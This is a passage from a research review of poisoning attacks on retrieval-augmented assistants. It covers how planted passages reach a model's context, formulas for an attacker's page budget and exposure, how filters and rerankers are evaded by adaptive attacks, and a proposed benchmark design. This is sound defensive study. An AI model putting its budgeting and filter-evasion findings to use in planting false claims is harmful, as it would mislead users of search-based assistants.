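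| No filtering after the first search | Falls from 57.5% to 41.5% with hybrid retrieval and a reranker | Qian |
| Few rival passages | Falls from 62% to 11% on NQ with more correct texts | Zhang, Xin and colleagues |
| Older answering models | 77–87% for Llama-2-13B, 23–40% for GPT-4o | Jiao and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for rival passages and newer models. Each comparison changes one condition, and the ASR drops by more than half in most cases. The effect of newer models probably varies by question, because a model can resist a false claim only if it knows enough to doubt it. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, resisted invented brands far better than invented add-ons for AI agents. The three datasets are seven to ten years old, so current models have had time to learn the answers. For questions about recent events and internal documents, the 2023 results may be a better guide than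 the age of the model tested suggests.

The evidence that filtering reduces attack success is weaker, because attackers who know the reranker recover part of the loss. Qian's attack also differs from PoisonedRAG, whose plain passages filtering might affect less.

Zou and colleagues' instructions to the model may also have inflated the ASR. They told it to answer from the supplied texts and to admit that it didn't know if the answer wasn't there, which gave it less reason to rely on what it learned in training. Assistants allowed to use both sources could reject more false claims, but Zou and colleagues did not test the attack with different instructions.

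### Gaps that make the threat look smaller

Most benchmark attackers write their passages once and get no feedback on them. Kumar and Sahaym gave one attacker up to 500 attempts per passage, with feedback on whether the researchers' own filter had let it through, and 97.7% of the resulting passages passed. Jiao and colleagues' adaptive attack on GuardRAG had an attack success rate of only 23%, but the ordinary attack on the same filter had done far worse. There is therefore good evidence that adapting to a filter helps attackers, but how much it helps depends on the filter and on how much feedback they get. Outsiders can't normally see a filter's decisions, although an assistant that lists its sources reveals some of them.

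The evidence on mass publishing is thinner. GPT-4 needed an average of only 1.2–2.7 attempts to write each PoisonedRAG passage, so 500 passages take little more effort than five. Benchmarks usually stop at five because the model is given only five retrieved passages. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50, the ASR kept rising as they planted more. But they put every passage straight into the corpus. On the web, an attacker also needs sites that a search engine will index and rank, and Google publishes no figures on how many mass-produced pages make it into its results. Being able to write passages easily surely helps an attacker, but these experiments don't measure how much.

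The evidence on questions with almost no honest coverage comes from live tests of data voids, in which a single page was sometimes enough. NQ leaves out such questions, and an attacker who can choose the question will prefer them.

It is unclear whether leaving out spam and rival attackers makes benchmarks overstate or understate attack success. Spam would give planted passages more competition, but low-quality text is easy to outrank, and spam would also make filters remove more legitimate pages that look like it. Two attackers promoting different false answers would compete for the same slots, which could lower each one's ASR without helping the user. Kumar and Sahaym didn't test competing attackers. The closest evidence is the camera test by Nestaas and colleagues, in which a fourth manipulated page did worse than it would have with its text unchanged.

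### What a better benchmark would record

A better benchmark would give every text a source and a date and keep adding new texts during the test. For each question, it would count the clean texts that contain the correct answer, so readers could tell a well-covered subject from an obscure one. It would log every planted passage at each stage, from the first search to the final context, and repeat the search after every change to the text. Kumar and Sahaym also ask researchers to report how often planted passages contain the question and how their lengths compare with those of clean passages. They recommend at least two tests that each remove one giveaway, and ask for miss rates and false positive rates at the threshold an operator would use.

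Some existing work covers part of what static corpora leave out. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds correct texts to the corpus and, according to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, reports false positive rates for 13 attacks and seven defences. But its planted passages still contain the exact question. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) records the rank of the planted passage and its margin over the best clean one.

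Yin and colleagues go furthest in following a text through the system, by rerunning the search after each edit to a product listing and counting how many edited listings remain at each stage. Earlier tests of the same attacks assumed that the search would always return the edited listing. In the new test, it returned 80% of the listings that had ranked tenth before the edit and 88.5% of those that had ranked sixth. But the task is product recommendation from a fixed catalogue, so the test can't show how a planted claim competes with a correct answer or a recent update.

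Adding source data to a benchmark can make planted passages too easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym had to invent sources for their planted passages because three of the four attacks they tested specify none. The source label alone then identified every planted passage, so any filter that used it got a perfect but meaningless score. A realistic benchmark would have to put some planted passages on sites that also publish legitimate text, as the WARP experiments did with Reddit threads.

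## Calculating the budget for a whole pipeline

An operator can estimate a poison budget for the whole system by logging how many planted passages reach the model and testing how often the model gives the attacker's answer with a given number of them in its context. This doesn't require working out what each stage did to the passages.

### A formula for the attack success rate

Let $J$ be the number of planted passages in the final context. It lies between zero and m, and it varies between runs of the same question. Let $g(j)$ be the share of answers that give the attacker's answer when exactly $j$ planted passages are in the context. For one question,

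$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_{j=0}^{m}P(J=j)\,g(j)$$

The system's ASR is the average of this sum over the questions users ask. Exposure is the probability that $J$ is at least one. Deduplication, chunking, reranking, source weighting and live search all change $P(J=j)$, but they affect $g(j)$ only by changing which clean passages appear beside the planted ones.

The sum includes $j=0$ because a system sometimes gives the attacker's answer without any attack. Before planting anything, Dahal and Xiong used string matching and found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA answers from Llama-3-8B and 8 of 100 from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A test without this baseline would count those errors as successful attacks.

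### Five pages with a 30% chance each

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a commercial assistant. Suppose an attacker publishes five pages, each with a probability $p$ = 0.3 of reaching a five-passage context, independently of the others. The chance that $j$ of $N$ pages arrive is then

$$P(J=j)=\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}$$

The values of $g(j)$ below come from the test in which Zou and colleagues fixed the number of planted passages among five. They used NQ questions and PaLM 2, a 2023 model. The example assumes $g(0)$ is zero.

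| Planted passages in the context | Probability | Success rate $g(j)$ | Contribution to the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 36.0% | 48% | 17.3 points |
| 2 | 30.9% | 76% | 23.5 points |
| 3 | 13.2% | 84% | 11.1 points |
| 4 | 2.8% | 90% | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2 points |
| All | 100% | | 54.7% |

Exposure is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, and the ASR is 55%, compared with 97% when the same number of passages went straight into the benchmark corpus. To reach an exposure of $E$, the attacker needs

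$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1-E)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pages. For 95% exposure this gives nine pages, and the ASR would be about 75%. An ASR of 90% would take 15 pages, if more than five arrivals count as five. If each page had only a 5% chance of reaching the context, 95% exposure would take 59 pages.

### Newer models and stricter scoring

The result depends heavily on $g(j)$, and the values for PaLM 2 are probably too high for current systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis, tested 150 questions about UK building regulations on a 2026 DeepSeek model. LightRAG retrieves text chunks and searches a graph of facts that a language model extracted from the documents. The model received up to 20 chunks, four times as many passages as in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

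The answers cited at least 99% of the planted passages, so exposure was nearly complete at every budget, but the ASR averaged only 13% with one planted passage per question, 16% with three and 24% with five. Using these values for $g(j)$, with linear interpolation for two and four passages, lowers the ASR in the example from 55% to 12%. An attacker would not reach an ASR of 90% even with all five pages in the context.

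Some of the difference comes from scoring, because the thesis counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal. The correct value was missing from 61% of the answers with five planted passages, so the attack did much more damage than the 24% suggests. The newer model, the longer context and the subject may also have lowered the rate, but the thesis didn't test them separately.

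The scoring method can change $g(j)$ a lot even when the responses stay the same. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per NQ question and, using string matching, found the attacker's answer in 64% of Llama-3-8B's responses. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false claim, it counted 42%. It labelled some of the others uncertain, so 42% may be slightly low.

Dahal and Xiong also looked at why $g(j)$ rises with $j$. With five planted passages per question, 92 of the 100 NQ attacks succeeded, and in 91 of these at least one planted passage was enough without the other four, so the passages rarely needed each other's support. Extra passages probably help by displacing clean text and by adding chances that one of them changes the model's answer. But the five planted passages had taken nearly every slot, so a single passage in this control had little clean text to compete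 with. The 91 is therefore a poor estimate of $g(1)$ on the open web.

### When the pages succeed or fail together

The example assumes that the five pages have independent chances, which is the best case for an attacker who adds pages. Real pages for the same question compete with the same legitimate pages, and a filter may merge similar passages or ignore a whole site. The table shows how this dependence changes exposure. A page has an average chance of 30% in the first row and the last three.

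| Chance of reaching the context | One page | Five pages | 20 pages | Pages for 95% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, independent | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 5%, independent | 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 55% for half of the questions, 5% for the rest | 30% | 60% | 82% | 45 |
| 30%, with one shared outcome in half of the runs | 30% | 57% | 65% | Impossible |
| 30%, with all pages treated as one source | 30% | 30% | 30% | Impossible |

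The third row shows why the average over questions has to be taken last. The average page has the same chance as in the first row, but the attacker needs five times as many pages because questions with strong honest competition lower the average across questions. An attacker who can choose the questions would avoid those.

The fourth row comes from a simple model of correlation. Suppose that in a share $\rho$ of runs all the pages get in or stay out together, and that in the remaining runs they are independent. Exposure is then

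$$\rho\,p+(1-\rho)\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

and it can never exceed $1-\rho(1-p)$, however many pages the attacker publishes. The WARP tests on research agents give a rough idea of $\rho$. The rise in exposure when the researchers altered three pages instead of one corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.85 for Co-STORM, 0.47 for STORM and 0.37 for OmniThink. The true correlation was probably lower, because the agents retrieved the second and third pages less often than the first, and the formula assumes equal chances.

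Corpus size doesn't appear in any of these calculations. It matters only if the added texts outrank the planted ones and so reduce $p$. That hardly happened when Zou and colleagues moved the NQ questions to the larger Wikipedia corpus. If $p$ falls from 30% to 5%, the budget grows more than sixfold, and correlated pages can make the target impossible to reach.

Exposure and conditional success are also likely to rise together, since both are easier to achieve on questions with few honest pages. Suppose exposure is 50% and conditional success is 80% for half of the questions, and 10% and 20% for the other half. Multiplying the averages gives an ASR of 15%, but the true figure is 21%.

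### Why losses from separate papers don't multiply

Multiplying the losses that different papers report is not a substitute for these measurements. PoisonedRAG had a 97% ASR on NQ. About 15% of successful attacks still worked after chunking and reranking in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, 18% still worked when texts with the correct answer were added in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, and 74% still worked when an agent wrote its own queries in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Multiplying these figures gives an ASR of 2%, which would make the attack look almost harmless.

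CRCP, an adaptive attack, kept 99% of its successes through the same chunking and reranking. Replacing 15% with 99% raises the product from 2% to 13%. The 15% comes from one attack on one pipeline and may not apply to short passages.

The stages also affect each other. A reranker can push a planted passage out of the context only if enough other passages score higher, and adding correct texts supplies such passages. Reranking might therefore do more in a corpus with many correct texts, in which case the product would understate the protection. Differences between questions can make the product overstate it. Suppose 80% of planted passages pass each of two stages for half of the questions, and 20% pass each stage for the rest. Each stage passes 50% on average, so the product is 25%, but 34% of the passages survive both stages because most of those that pass the first belong to the questions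 with the 80% rate.

A filter's effect can also depend on the budget. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores show an unusual pattern, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean contexts. On HotpotQA, each detector stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that planted one passage per question, but none of 96 that planted five. Presumably one planted passage stands out among four clean ones, while five similar passages leave no gap in the scores. A single loss figure for either detector would be badly wrong for at least one of the two budgets.

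Papers also divide by different totals. *InceptionRAG* reports a "bypass rate", which covers only attacks that had succeeded without a defence, so it leaves out questions where the attack succeeds only with the defence on. Dahal and Xiong counted such cases for their adapted version of TrustRAG. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, 60 of 100 attacks succeeded without the defence, and TrustRAG stopped 20 of them, a bypass rate of 67%. Multiplying 60% by 67% gives 40%, but the measured success rate with the defence was still 60%, because the attacker's answer also appeared for 20 questions where the attack had failed without it. These figures come from string matching. When Dahal and Xiong read the answers, only 6 of the 20 new cases endorsed the false claim, so multiplying the rates still underestimated the attack's success, but by less than string matching implied.

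Within one study, multiplying the effects of separate pipeline stages can predict their combined effect. In Qian's tests, hybrid retrieval alone kept 91% of the attack success rate (ASR) and reranking alone kept 81%, which predicts an ASR of 42.6% for the two together. The measured ASR was 41.5%. But Qian used the same attack, corpus, questions and model in every condition, and the attack didn't take the reranker into account.

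### An experiment that would measure transfer

A study of how well benchmark budgets carry over to production would need to hold the attacks fixed and vary the pipeline. It could use four kinds of planted text: ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, passages with varied wording, a single-document attack, and an attack built for chunking and reranking. The researchers would switch deduplication, chunking, reranking and source weighting on and off in all 16 combinations, with budgets of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 passages per question and a run with no planted text for comparison.

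That makes 320 attack conditions, or 96,000 searches with 300 questions. Searches are cheap because exposure can be read from the final context without generating an answer. The researchers could then generate answers for a smaller set of conditions and measure $g(j)$ there. They should report exposure and conditional success separately for every condition, along with refusals and accuracy on clean text. For any two stages $A$ and $B$, one ratio shows whether the losses multiply:

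$$R=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{AB}\;\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{A}\;\mathrm{ASR}_{B}}$$

If they do, $R$ is 1. If the pair protects less than the product predicts, $R$ is greater than 1. Qian's figures give 0.97.

The LightRAG thesis shows that a small team can run such a design. Its author registered the hypotheses and thresholds before the first attack, then ran three defence layers in all eight combinations, three times each. One layer filtered chunks by source, another compared the graph with a table of official values, and the third checked each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cited. Every combination with the third layer kept the ASR low by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 points. Judged by ASR alone, those combinations would have ranked among the best defences. However, the full set of combinations was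 run on only one attack, with five planted passages per question, so the results can't show how a layer's effect changes with the budget.

The thesis also found that text from unregistered documents could get past its source filter. The filter removed chunks of those documents, but the graph's descriptions of entities and relations came from the same documents and had no record of their source. When the author added a legitimate amendment without registering it, its wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions that could be checked. A transfer experiment should therefore log the exact text the model received, because a list of the chunks that passed the filter would have omitted the amendment's wording.

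Adaptive attacks need their own runs for each combination of stages. Researchers should state how many attempts the attacker gets and what access the attacker has, such as knowing the type of reranker but not its scores. They could also tune the text against one reranker and test it on another. In the thesis, the adaptive attack recovered nothing against the full defence. This is unsurprising because the source filter removed every chunk from an unregistered document regardless of content, and rewriting a passage doesn't change its source.

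Samples of 100 questions are too small for this work. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, groups of ten questions shared planted passages, so the results within a group were not independent. TrustRAG's effect on the HotpotQA attacks with one planted passage, measured by string matching, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 points worse to 13 points better. Measuring an interaction takes even more data because it compares four conditions instead of two. In the thesis, restarting the system also changed the outcome for 8 of 72 poisoned questions, more than the five-question gain its test could detect. Each attack and its control should therefore run in the same session.

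Live search is the only stage that people outside the search company can't switch off or copy, so researchers would have to estimate its $p$ separately, by repeating searches that could return comparable honest pages. If such a page never appears in $n$ runs and $p$ is at its 95% upper limit, an attacker would need $n$ independent pages for 95% exposure. After 20 runs without an appearance, the estimated budget is therefore at least 20 pages, and it remains possible that no number would be enough.
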